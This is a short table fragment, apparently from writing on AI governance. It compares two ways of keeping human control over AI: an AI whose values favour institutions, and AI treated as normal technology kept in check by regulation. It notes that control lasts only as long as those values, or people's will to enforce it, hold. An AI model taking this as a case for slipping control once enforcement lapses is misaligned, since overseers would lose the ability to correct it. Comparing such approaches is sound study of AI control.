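| AI that values institutions | Choice and testing of its values | Institutions last as long as those values do |
| AI as normal technology | Decisions to keep control, backed by regulation | People stay in charge as long as they insist on it and can enforce it |
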